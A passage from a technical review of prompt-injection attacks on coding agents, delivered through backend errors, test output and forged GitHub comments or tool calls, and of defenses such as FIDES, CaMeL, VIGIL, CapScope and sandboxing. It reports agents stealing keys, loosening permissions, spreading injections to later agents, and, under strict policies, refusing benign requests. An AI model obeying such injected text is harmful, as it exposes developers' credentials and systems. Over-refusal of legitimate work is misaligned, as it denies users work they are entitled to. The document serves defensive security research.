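Doubling the number of attempts more than doubled the tokens for every model, because each new prompt repeats the conversation so far. If the prompt starts at *b* tokens and each attempt adds *a* more, the model processes roughly *bN* + *aN*²/2 tokens over *N* attempts. Doubling *N* doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the total should grow by a factor between 2 and 4. The measured factors ranged from 2.2 for GPT-5.4-mini to 3.4 for Codestral.

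These averages cover only the trials in which the agent made all the attempts, and the harness had no step limit. A cap on steps or spending would stop the loop early. This is one of the few CARI attacks that a simple setting could contain without anyone recognizing the message as hostile.

### Staged attacks and spread to fresh agents

A live component can also adapt its requests to what the agent does. In one test, the first message was a request to collect the machine's network identity. After the component detected that the agent had done this, it requested the DNS settings and then credentials. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codestral each completed all three stages in 15 of 15 trials. Text planted in a file is fixed in advance, so an attacker can't use it to make one request depend on the success of another in this way.

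In another test, a message from the backend told the first agent to send out the machine's IP address and create a new test interface containing an equivalent message. A second agent, which shared no memory or conversation with the first, then ran the new interface, followed its message and created another interface for the next agent. With each of the three models, the chain reached the fifth agent, where Fu and colleagues had planned to stop.

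They present this as proof that such spread is possible, not as an estimate of how far it would go. They built the chain around one of the three actions that had succeeded in every trial of the main study, and had each new agent run the file the last one had made. In a real project, someone would have to accept the file into the shared code, and another person's agent would have to run it. Only the first message came from the hostile backend. After that, the text was in test files that agents had written, so the person who ran the first agent would appear in the project's history as the author of the second attack.

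Fu and colleagues also connected ten agents to one hostile backend, which used a different attack on each. On average, it compromised 8.5 of the ten agents when they ran GPT-5.4-mini and 9.8 when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates almost exactly match those from the Python trials in the main study, as one would expect if each agent faced only its own attack. The test adds little about the attack, but it illustrates that one shared service can reach many people.

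### Codex and Claude Code

The product test used the original messages on the Python application, with 15 trials per attack. For GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% in mini-swe-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code.

Compliance varied sharply by attack. Neither product loosened the permissions or let the attacker's SSH key log in, and they collected account information in only 2 of 30 trials. On the other seven attacks, Codex complied in 90 of 105 trials and Claude Code in 88 of 105. When Fu and colleagues made the messages for the first three attacks less explicit, success rose to between 33% and 73%, so the products had reacted at least partly to the wording and not only to the action.

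According to Fu and colleagues, both products' default settings in these trials allowed shell commands, file access and connections to the local test servers without human approval. The rates therefore apply to agents that run unattended. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a user who reads the approval prompts might stop some of these attacks. Such a user would have a fair chance of catching a command that sends a private key to another service, but not a request to rebuild a cache.

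Ordinary injections seem to succeed much less often against the same products. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases in which the hostile text is in an email, a file or a web page. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same pairing as in CARI, followed the text in 16.7% of cases (5 of 30), and Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 23.3% (7 of 30). The tasks and requested actions differ from CARI's, so the gap can't be attributed to placement alone, but its direction matches the result of the placement test.

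A public competition produced far lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all of the roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 participants, including failed drafts, whereas CARI reused ten finished messages. The competition also usually required the model to hide the attack in its final reply, which CARI did not. The two sets of rates are compatible, because an attacker may need dozens of attempts to find a message that works and can then send it to many agents.

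### Why VATS found no successes

The zero that Patel and Pai reported also included Codex, but their test and CARI's differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | VATS product test | CARI product test |
|---|---|---|
| Products and models | Codex with GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Hostile component | A search tool | The backend that the failing test checks |
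| Another way to finish the task | Built-in search | None obvious |
| Requested action | Email workspace data to an outside address | Ten actions, with any data going to a local service |
| Guidance file in the repository | Yes | None reported |
| Human approval | Required for sensitive commands | Not required |

The requested action may explain much of the difference in results. With the same product, model and settings, attacks on Codex ranged from 15 successes in 15 trials to none, depending on what the message requested. An experiment that tests only one action can therefore record no successes even if the product is vulnerable to many others. Emailing files to a stranger is also an unusually conspicuous request, whereas CARI's messages about keys asked the agent to send the keys to a local service, as data that the failing test supposedly needed.

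The models also had very different baseline compliance rates. GPT-5.4-mini complied with 84.7% of the CARI attacks in mini-swe-agent, while GPT-5.5 complied with 23% of the VATS error messages when tested outside any product. Even if Codex protected both models equally, VATS would have had far fewer successful attacks.

The agents in CARI also had no substitute for the failing component. They had to get a test to pass against a backend that kept failing, and the only suggested fix came from the attacker.

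The guidance files may have mattered too. According to a caption in the VATS paper, constraints in Codex's AGENTS.md stopped the attack, which suggests that the file contained more than instructions for using the search tool. Of these factors, only the requested action has direct support, because its effect shows up within CARI itself.

### Warnings and policies in the prompt

Fu and colleagues tried two additions to the system prompt. The first warns generally that command output, test failures and tool responses may contain misleading or unsafe instructions, and advises the agent to reject harmful requests. The second is an explicit security policy that takes priority over everything else. It forbids classes of action, including reading secrets, sending local information elsewhere, changing permissions or login keys, deleting histories, and repeating a step a fixed number of times because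 of an instruction in a message.

They also measured how often the agent completed legitimate requests with these additions in place. For each attack, they wrote a legitimate request that arrived through the same failing test and, where possible, involved a similar operation. For example, they paired installing an untrusted package with installing a package the project needed. The benign compliance rate is the share of these legitimate requests that the agent completed. Each figure below comes from 150 trials. The last column subtracts the attack success rate from the benign compliance rate, so an agent that complied with both kinds of request equally often would score zero.

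| Added to the prompt | Model | Attack success | Benign compliance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% | 5 |
| Generic warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% | 23 |
| Explicit policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% | 55 |
| Explicit policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9 |

The warning had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It seems to have helped GPT-5.4-mini, which complied in 127 of 150 Python trials in the main study and in 99 with the warning. But 15 of the 28 prevented attacks were package installations, and with the warning the model also refused all 15 legitimate installations. Another 8 were retry loops, where the warning worked as hoped, because the model still rebuilt the cache once in response to a legitimate message.

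The policy stopped most attacks on both models, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at distinguishing them from legitimate requests. GPT-5.4-mini refused most requests of both kinds, and in two cases it complied with the malicious request more often than with the benign one. It deleted its session history in 8 of 15 trials but never cleared stale cache files when legitimately asked to, and it loosened permissions in 9 of 15 malicious trials and 2 of 15 benign ones. Both models always refused the benign counterpart to the API-key theft, although it only involved registering a harmless to-do item and no key.

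The policy's attack figures are probably a best case, because Fu and colleagues wrote the policy with the ten attacks in mind, tested it on the same ten, and didn't try messages reworded to get around it.

The benign figures may exaggerate the drawback, though. One of the legitimate requests was to let a company's CI system log in by SSH, which reached the agent only as text in a test failure. A developer might prefer an agent that refused to add a login key on that basis and asked first. The argument about authority that motivates CARI implies that a backend has no more right to request this change when the request is harmless. Benign compliance counts the refusal as an error because it depends on whether the request was harmless, not on who was entitled to make it.

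Other experiments with security instructions had similar results. The passive prompt that Shah tested also stopped most attacks, by forbidding all repairs. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.4 explicit security rules and had it work in repositories with malicious code. The rules made the agent warn the user more often but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The harm in that study came from running the code rather than following its text, and the riskiest task was running the tests, at 45.5%.

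### From a to-do list to a pull request

Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work wherever an agent has to act on another party's errors, but don't claim the rates would carry over to production systems. Their application has five API operations. In a large project, the agent would have more code to inspect, more possible causes to consider and perhaps fewer permissions.

The main study also used responses from a backend, although Fu and colleagues say that test failures, CI output or logs could carry the same messages. A contributor's test in a pull request has the same timing advantage because its message arrives while the agent is trying to make the test pass. But the agent can check that message against the test's source code, which is often impossible with a remote service. The contributor's code also runs on the victim's side, where an outside backend can do harm only if the agent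 cooperates. CARI therefore represents a hostile service more closely than a hostile pull request. Nobody seems to have repeated the placement experiment with a contributor's test in the third position.

### Newer models

The models tested in the CARI paper were no longer the strongest available when it appeared. No independent replication seems to exist, but two later studies tested related attacks on newer models, and those attacks succeeded much less often.

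In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), the attacker also writes an error message from a service that the agent must use. The agent sends an invoice, opens a support ticket or charges a payment, and the request times out. The attacker then uses the error message to recommend a harmful recovery step, such as sending the invoice to a different address. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Luna never attempted an unauthorized action in 324 trials with hostile messages. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, running in Claude Code, never did so in another 324.

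Unlike the CARI agents, these agents were told to check the status of the original request after a timeout and repeat it unchanged if it had not gone through. In a separate test with milder messages, Retinraj removed these steps and left one sentence to clarify the goal. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still attempted nothing unauthorized and finished 134 of 144 tasks correctly. However, the hostile text reduced the number of tasks GPT-6 Luna finished from 70 of 72 to 62 of 72.

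The larger problem is that no model in the new trials followed any of the messages, so the trials can't show whether the models were strong or the attacks were weak. An older Qwen model had followed a hostile message in a few earlier runs, but only on one task. Retinraj says his result does not refute VATS, and the same caution applies to CARI. Running the ten CARI messages unchanged on these models would answer the question much more directly.

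Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 real attacks on other people's agents. When they replayed these against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. The attackers had planted the text in advance, mostly where an agent would read it as background. These attacks resemble CARI's document more than its live error, and the document also rarely worked on the older models.

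## Why command output escapes trust labels, and what can replace them

A trust label is meant to let the harness block dangerous actions that follow from a stranger's text, even when that text has misled the model. This works reasonably well for an email or a web page, which comes entirely from outside, but badly for program output, because the harness can't determine who wrote which part.

### Labels by role and by tool

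The simplest trust label is a message's role. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that names its source: system, user, assistant or tool. Model developers train their models to give some roles more weight than others. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat an instruction in a test log as information. The roles are less distinct in Anthropic's interface, which delivers tool results inside user messages.

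A role applies to the whole message. A compiler's correct advice to call a different function and a contributor's imitation of such advice arrive in the same tool result, so the role can't help the model choose between them. The model can't ignore both either, because it would lose the correct advice.

Developers can also label each tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains an experimental feature for doing this in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example agent sorts incoming GitHub issues. The tool that fetches an issue marks the text as untrusted because anyone can open an issue. The tool that reads repository files marks their text as trusted, although a stranger may have written them if the project accepts outside contributions.

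A tool with no label also counts as trusted. Microsoft lists this default as a limitation and asks developers whether to reverse it. If a developer gave this agent a test-running tool and forgot the label, every contributor's assertion messages would count as trusted. Labeling by tool can also give the same text different labels. A page the agent opens with a web tool may count as external, while the same page printed by `curl` takes whatever label the developer gave the shell.

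A more cautious developer can mark all tool output as untrusted. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a harness for healthcare agents that does this with markers in the prompt. It claims only that the markers make the agent less likely to follow an injected instruction. The markers don't help an agent decide which lines of a test log to act on, because every line has the same mark.

Many coding products rely mainly on restricting actions instead. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini Code Assist ask the user before they write a file or run a command. This requires no trust label, but it depends on the user reading the approval prompts.

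### What the operating system records

A harness could try to label program output in smaller pieces, but even single lines would be too large. The contributor to the invented invoice project wrote parts of five lines but no complete line. The harness would need to know who wrote each phrase, and nothing in the system records that.

The pipe that carries program output to the harness doesn't identify the sender. An operating system can log which process made each write, so a harness that traced processes could tell the compiler's output from the test runner's. But pytest imports the contributor's code and runs it inside its own process, so the log would attribute the test's output to pytest as well.

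Even a perfect record of which process output each line would not identify who wrote the text in it. When a shop's website logs what a visitor typed into the quantity field, the website's process writes a line containing the visitor's words. Likewise, pytest's own code prints the assertion message that a contributor wrote.

Code inside the test process can print anything the framework can, including a false summary or a compiler warning about a file that compiled cleanly, so the layout of a line is not evidence of what produced it. In Python, a test can also replace the framework's reporting functions while it runs, making pytest itself print a false result.

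Digital signatures help in some related cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a more permissive label. A signature can show that a document hasn't changed since its author signed it, but a test log doesn't exist until the test runs. A build server could sign the log afterward, which would prove that the log came from that server but wouldn't remove the contributor's sentence. jqwik 1.10.0, for example, printed an instruction to agents even though its origin was accurately recorded.

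### Forged comments, tool calls and errors

Without a reliable record of where a text came from, a model has to judge its source by its appearance, which an attacker can forge. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes attacks that made models mistake an attacker's text for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on false information.

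In one attack, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. A stranger has posted a comment that contains a fake second comment, complete with a maintainer's name and role. The agent mistakes the fake comment for a real one and runs the command in it.

Another attack targets code review by putting a fake tool call and result in a pull request's description. The fake result shows a harmless change, so the model treats the code as already inspected and merges the pull request without fetching the real, malicious change. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three products prompted the user for approval first, but the explanation they gave relied on the forged record.

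Fake fields don't have to match the real format exactly to fool a language model. GitHub's tools put a backslash before any quotation mark inside a comment, which keeps an ordinary parser from confusing the comment's text with the fields around it, but language models still confuse them. In tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, six models returned the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. With GPT-5.2, dollar signs in place of the quotation marks worked almost as well as the escaped marks (38.8% against 41.8%). The overall structure mattered more, and success fell to between 11.8% and 20.0% across the models when the fake fields didn't form a complete entry.

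Removing every character that could look like structure cut the attack's success rate to 3.0% or less on JSON. But accuracy on benign data fell from above 80% to around 70%, because file paths and web addresses contain the same characters. Accuracy would probably fall at least as much on test output, which is full of code fragments and paths.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, was vulnerable to a cruder imitation of tool output. As Willison (2026) recounts on his weblog, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that Cline's repository ran Claude Code on every new issue, with permission to use the shell. An attacker could open an issue whose title began with "Tool error", though no tool had failed, and claimed that the agent had to install a package before it could use GitHub's command-line program. The project's workflow pasted the title straight into the prompt instead of returning it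 in a tool result, so a label based on message roles would have given it the same rank as the developers' own instructions.

The job that sorted issues could not access the keys for publishing releases, but it shared a cache of downloaded packages with the nightly release job. An attacker who controlled the first job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the old entries, then plant files that the release job would load. Cline's maintainers did not deal with Khan's report promptly, and an unknown attacker published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. Willison gives the fake tool error as an example of a title that would work, so the real attacker may have used different wording.

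Scanners are poor at detecting this kind of forgery because they search for instructions, and a false author name contains none. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the open classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of 108 forgeries. A second product, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 of the 108 through. It sent the other 14 to a person for review but gave the right reason in only one case. Shah's detectors also missed almost every command in a cloud log.

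Without any added defense, ordinary injections succeeded against GPT-5.2, the model in these tests, only 0.2% of the time, but the forgeries succeeded 49.1% of the time. Better training against instructions in data evidently doesn't train a model to check where the data came from.

### The least trusted label wins

Costa and colleagues work at Microsoft, and the Agent Framework feature is based on their system, FIDES. It uses information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels each piece of data and then works out a label for everything derived from it. In the simplest version, a label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a mixture takes the least trusted label among its ingredients. For a conversation of *n* messages, with ⊔ as the sign for mixing:

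$$
\ell_{\text{conversation}}=\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2\sqcup\cdots\sqcup\ell_n,\qquad T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U\sqcup U=U
$$

One untrusted message therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted. The model's next tool call takes the same label, because nobody can reliably trace which part of a prompt influenced which part of the reply. The harness checks the label against a policy before executing the call. A typical policy permits a consequential action, such as sending an email, only from a trusted conversation. Ordinary code makes this check, so it works even if an injection has completely manipulated the model.

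With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. With the same policies enforced, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

A label can also list everyone who may have contributed to a text, and text mixed from several sources then gets their combined list. For the invoice example, that list would contain the compiler, the test framework, the project's maintainers and the contributor. In a test run, the first result already has every name on its list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", in which this happens to every piece of data and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

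CaMeL, a system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how a model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. The planning model doesn't read untrusted results, so an injected sentence can't change the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this feature of both CaMeL and FIDES to the "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads.

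In Choi and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's strictest mode was the only defense that stopped all 108 forgeries, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of the forgeries through. The researchers attribute this to a programming error that removed the untrusted label from a value when the reading model extracted it from a tool result. CaMeL's guarantee depends on every step passing the label along.

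### A session after its first test run

Suppose a harness applied the two-label rule to the invoice project, with edits, commands and commits all counted as consequential actions.

| Step | Conversation before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `cargo test` | Trusted: it contains only the user's request | Allowed |
| The agent opens `src/invoice.rs` | Untrusted: it contains the test output | Allowed, because reading is not consequential |
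| The agent corrects the rounding | Untrusted | Blocked |
| The agent reruns the tests | Untrusted | Blocked |
| The agent commits the fix | Untrusted | Blocked |

The agent can run the test suite once and report the output, but it can't repair anything afterward, even if the output contained no attack. Opening a source file before the first test would also have prevented repairs if the harness treated the repository as untrusted, as Bouras and colleagues do.

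Costa and colleagues call the tasks that suffer "data-dependent", meaning that the right actions vary with the data. "Fix the failing tests" is data-dependent because the agent has to know what failed before it can choose an edit. A data-independent task, such as "run the tests and save the log", can be completed by one fixed sequence of actions whatever the data contain.

A developer could relax the rule in several ways, each with a drawback. Microsoft's software can ask the user to approve a blocked action, but in this session it would ask about every edit and every rerun, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them. If the harness exempted edits within the project, the agent could work again, but the signing-key attack would also be possible because it needs only such an edit. Removing the test output from the conversation would restore the trusted label, but the agent would no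 longer know what failed. Microsoft is considering labels that expire when old messages leave the conversation, and the survey lists how to relax labels safely as an unsolved problem in the field.

### Isolating the reader

FIDES tries to avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main conversation. When a tool returns such text, the harness stores it and gives the planning model only a variable name for it. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If it needs information from the text, it sends a question to a second model, which reads the text but has no tools.

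The planning model also fixes the form of the answer. The form might be yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, and FIDES adds it to the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, while blocking untrusted free text. For test output, the planning model could ask whether `rounds_half_up` failed, and then which of the project's 200 source files the failure points to. The second answer carries less than eight bits, too few to hold an injected instruction.

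A free-text summary would be more useful for debugging, but it has to remain untrusted. *SPA* (2026), which describes another system of this type, applies this rule to a summary of a suspicious email. If the summary were trusted, an attacker could make an instruction trusted by getting the reading model to include it in the summary.

In Microsoft's current version, the isolated reader answers a single question and has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets such a reader call tools after it has read untrusted data, as long as the labels permit each call. The reader could then check an error message against the source code before it answers, without being able to edit the code.

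Isolation keeps instructions in the log from reaching the planning model, but the reader's answers can still be wrong. When Choi and colleagues ran CaMeL with the two models separated but its label checks switched off, 25.0% of the forgeries still succeeded because the reader extracted the attacker's value. A contributor could similarly cause the reader to report falsely that all tests had passed. Even that single-bit answer could do a lot of harm if an agent used it to decide whether to merge a pull request.

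### Parsed results and the remaining text

The harness may not need a second model for test output. Test frameworks can produce reports that an ordinary program can parse, and the harness could pass on only the fields with a fixed form: pass or fail, a file, a line number and any numbers the test compared. In the invoice project, the agent could probably find the rounding error from these fields alone.

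Some of these fields are less restricted than they appear, because a contributor chooses the names of tests and new files, and either name could contain a sentence. The harness could replace test names with numbers and accept only paths that existed before the contribution.

The test report can also be false, because the test framework writes it from inside the same process as the contributor's code. That code can alter the results or end the process early with exit code 0. Parsing the report limits what an attacker can put into the conversation, but a reliable verdict has to come from outside the process under test, for example from a separate program that compares the project's output with stored results.

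Random field names would protect parsed results against another kind of forgery. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the harness added an unpredictable suffix to every field name and told the model to trust only fields with that suffix. On JSON, this reduced the attack's success rate from at least 31.3% to at most 3.0%, with little loss of accuracy for most models. But in complete agent tasks, 28.7% of the attacks still worked, mostly because the attacker had added a false entry to a list and the agent counted it with the others. Adding the suffixes after the test process ends would keep them secret from the contributor's code. The suffixes would show where each field begins and ends, but not who supplied its value.

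The free text is harder to handle because the agent sometimes needs it to understand a failure. The harness could store this text and let an isolated reader answer questions about it. But an agent that knows only the file and line will often open the test, where the contributor's message is usually a literal beside the assertion.

It isn't clear how much less effective an attacker's message is when the agent reads it in source code instead of in error or test output. In CARI's placement experiment, the same words worked far better in a live error than in a document, which suggests a large difference. But when Bouras and colleagues placed an instruction in a source comment, it succeeded in 4 of 15 runs under a shared permission policy, the same rate as in pytest output.

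### Checking proposed actions

Labels restrict an action based on what the agent has read. A harness can also check the action itself. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent read tool results and explore possible next steps, but checks each step before the agent commits to it.

VIGIL first derives a set of limits from the user's request alone. It then rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and urgency while keeping the facts. For example, an order to run a tool becomes a statement of what the tool does. The agent proposes several ways to continue, and a language model checks whether each one stays within the limits and is necessary for the user's task. If one fails, the agent goes back and tries another.

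Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 959 attacks delivered through tools. In 150 of them, an error message recommended a harmful recovery step, and the table gives counts out of those 150. A task counts as finished only if the agent also resisted the attack. DRIFT is another system that updates its rules while the agent works.

| Defense | Attacks that worked, Qwen3-max | Tasks finished, Qwen3-max | Attacks that worked, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks finished, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
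|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 20 | 73 | 13 |
| Markers around outside text | 90 | 12 | 78 | 14 |
| Trained injection classifier | 49 | 6 | 43 | 7 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| DRIFT | 20 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| VIGIL | 5 | 22 | 4 | 19 |

CaMeL stopped all these attacks but finished almost no tasks, because its fixed plan left the agent no way to recover from the error. Marking the text as untrusted hardly helped. The classifier roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but with no attack present it cut the share of tasks Qwen3-max completed from 79.6% to 43.9%. VIGIL blocked nearly all the attacks and let the agent finish slightly more tasks than with no defense, though still only about one in seven.

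These counts also bear on the VATS hypothesis that instructions in errors are more persuasive. Without a defense, both models followed instructions in successful results more often than in errors (75.4% versus 67.3% for Qwen3-max, and 56.6% versus 48.7% for Gemini). The two sets of attacks used different texts, so this doesn't settle the question, but the comparison has far more cases (272 successful results and 150 errors) than the one in VATS.

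VIGIL's benchmark extends AgentDojo's office tasks, so it is uncertain how well VIGIL would protect a coding agent. A request to book a hotel implies fairly narrow limits, such as allowing the agent to pay a business but not a private person. But a request to fix the failing tests implies very little about which files to edit or which packages to install, since the agent learns this from the failures. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits may suit open-ended tasks poorly when new goals emerge from the data. A verifier might well reject a command that emails the workspace to a stranger, but it would have much more trouble judging a package that the error message describes as a missing dependency, because sometimes the package really is missing.

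The defense relies heavily on the verifier, which is also a language model and can make mistakes. Removing it raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-max from 8.1% to 45.1% across all five of the benchmark's categories.

### CapScope: limits on authority

CapScope, the harness that Bouras and colleagues built, doesn't need to judge either the text or the purpose of an action. It limits what each agent may do before any agent has read the repository:

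1. A separate model call receives the user's request and a list of the project's file names. From these it predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction, converts it into permissions and freezes them. Permissions to read and write cover particular paths. A permission to run a command covers a program and its first arguments, so permission for `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command joined to it.
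3. When one agent delegates work to another, the new agent gets only the permissions for its part of the task, and they can't exceed the frozen set.
4. Before every tool call, the harness looks for a permission that covers it. If that agent has none, the harness refuses.

The model never holds the permissions and can't edit them. An injected sentence can make the model request an action, but the request fails without the matching permission.

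Bouras and colleagues used five small Python repairs. In each, a coordinating agent diagnosed the problem, a runner ran the tests, a patcher edited the source and a verifier reran the tests. The researchers put an instruction in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored with the project), a source comment or the pytest output. The instruction was to run one of the project's own utilities or write to one of its files, neither of which the repair required. They tested each combination three times under each of four permission policies, for 300 runs in total.

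| Policy | Attacks carried out, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list was almost useless because the requested actions were ordinary and weren't on it. The shared policy was narrower, but it had to let every agent write source files so that the patcher could work. CapScope gave that permission to the patcher and withheld it from the runner, which read the hostile output.

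When the instruction was in the pytest output, the attack succeeded in 4 of 15 runs under the shared policy and in none of 15 under CapScope. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the policies were equally vulnerable, and the true success rate under CapScope could be as high as about 18%. The overall fall from 33 successful attacks to 3 is much stronger evidence that CapScope reduces them. All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md.

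The models were no better at resisting the text. In 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, an agent tried to carry out the injected action, and in 27 of those it tried repeatedly. Part of the longer running time came from these repeated attempts and from setting up each agent's permissions. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean, but the median was 208 seconds.

Seven repairs failed under CapScope. Two failed because the initial prediction left out a necessary write permission. In another two, the runner found the correct edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The other three ended with passing tests but counted as failures because they ran out of time. Bouras and colleagues disabled human approval throughout. A user who could grant the missing permission might have prevented the first two failures.

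Predicting the necessary files and commands would be harder for a large refactor or a dependency change than for these single-bug repairs. The prediction also relies on a list of file names, and a contributor can change that list by adding a file. Bouras and colleagues exclude attacks through file names from their evaluation.

CapScope can't protect against harmful use of a permission that the task requires. The patcher has to be able to edit the invoice code, so an injection that reached the patcher could make it introduce a different error there. The runner might also repeat the hostile text in its report, and the coordinator might then assign the attacker's edit to the patcher. If a single agent both ran the tests and edited the code, CapScope would have no separate roles to divide the permissions between, and its protection would probably be closer to the shared policy's.

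Most of the ten actions in CARI, such as adding an SSH key or sending out a private key, would require permissions that an ordinary repair doesn't need. The retry loop is an exception, because a runner is allowed to run the tests any number of times.

Fu and colleagues suggest tying permissions to the source of the feedback. Under such a rule, a backend's error message could not lead to a change in the developer's SSH settings. They leave the design to later work. The rule seems feasible for a remote service, since the harness can identify the server that sent the reply. In a test run, the harness can't separate the framework's output from the contributor's, so it would have to treat all of it as the contributor's.

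CapScope also checks only agents' tool calls. Once it allows `pytest`, the contributor's code runs with whatever access the test process has, so Bouras and colleagues think that process needs a sandbox too.

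## What a sandbox changes when the tests are hostile

A contributor whose test runs on a developer's machine can delete files and steal keys from inside that test. They have little reason to print instructions asking a language model to do the same, which is less reliable than running the code directly because the model may not follow them.

In some of the cases so far, the attacker gained little by writing to the agent. jqwik ran inside its users' test processes, so version 1.10.0 could have deleted their tests itself, and the package in Mozilla's demonstration could have fetched the payload itself.

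Printed text becomes useful when the agent can do something that the test process can't. Let *C* be the set of actions that the contributor's code can carry out alone, and *A* the set that the agent can carry out. By persuading the agent, the contributor gains at most

$$
G = A \setminus C,
$$

the actions in *A* that are not in *C*. If the agent and the tests have the same permissions, *G* is nearly empty and the objection holds. If the agent has a credential that the tests lack, the contributor may be able to use it through the agent, as a confused deputy.

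Sandboxing the tests makes *C* smaller, and *G* grows unless the sandbox also restricts the agent. The developer is still safer than before, because the attacker now needs a model to comply, whereas code alone used to be enough. But the sandbox also gives contributors a new reason to write to the agent.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What hostile code can do alone | What it gains through the agent | What still leaves the sandbox |
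|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared machine:** agent and tests run under the developer's account | Read keys, change files and use the network as the developer | Little extra access, but edits and explanations that fit the project | Everything, since there is no sandbox |
| **Shared sandbox:** agent and tests run in one isolated environment | Change the project's files and read whatever else is inside | Influence over the agent's report, plus any outside service the agent can use | Log text, changed files, commits and pull-request summaries |
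| **Tests-only sandbox:** the agent runs outside | The same, within the sandbox | The files, credentials, network access and tools that the agent has outside | Log text, and changed files if the sandbox shares the project folder; the agent then writes commits and summaries |
| **CI log:** an unprivileged job runs the tests, and an agent with a write token later reads the log | Use the job's computing time and print text | Whatever the token permits, such as pushing commits or moving release tags | Log text and saved reports, which the agent can turn into commits and summaries |

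The objection is most convincing on a shared machine. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that coding agents run with the same system permissions as the user. The tests they start have those permissions too. The agent may also be connected to outside services, but a process running under the same account can often read the saved credentials for them.

Even there, the objection depends on the attacker's code already running. Someone who sends a fake event to Sentry has no code on the machine, so everything the agent can do adds to what the attacker can do. Sometimes the agent itself starts the attacker's code. In a test by NVIDIA, the agent in the code editor Cursor blocked a direct command injection in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious Python package from a pull request. The package ran its payload during installation.

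In a shared sandbox, the agent and the tests can do nearly the same things, so what matters is what leaves the sandbox. A hostile test in the invoice project could overwrite `src/invoice.rs` while it runs, and the altered file could end up in the agent's patch without anyone persuading the agent to change it. But the test can't write the agent's explanation of the patch, so the contributor would still have to persuade the agent to describe the change as a rounding fix.

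Files written inside a sandbox can also do harm later, when they are used outside it. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If a test could plant one from inside the sandbox, the developer's next commit outside it would run the script with the developer's full permissions. Codex's local sandbox prevents this by making the `.git` folder read-only. A test could still plant code in other tests and build scripts, which have to stay writable because the agent's job is to edit them, and the developer will probably run those too.

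### NVIDIA's malicious Go library

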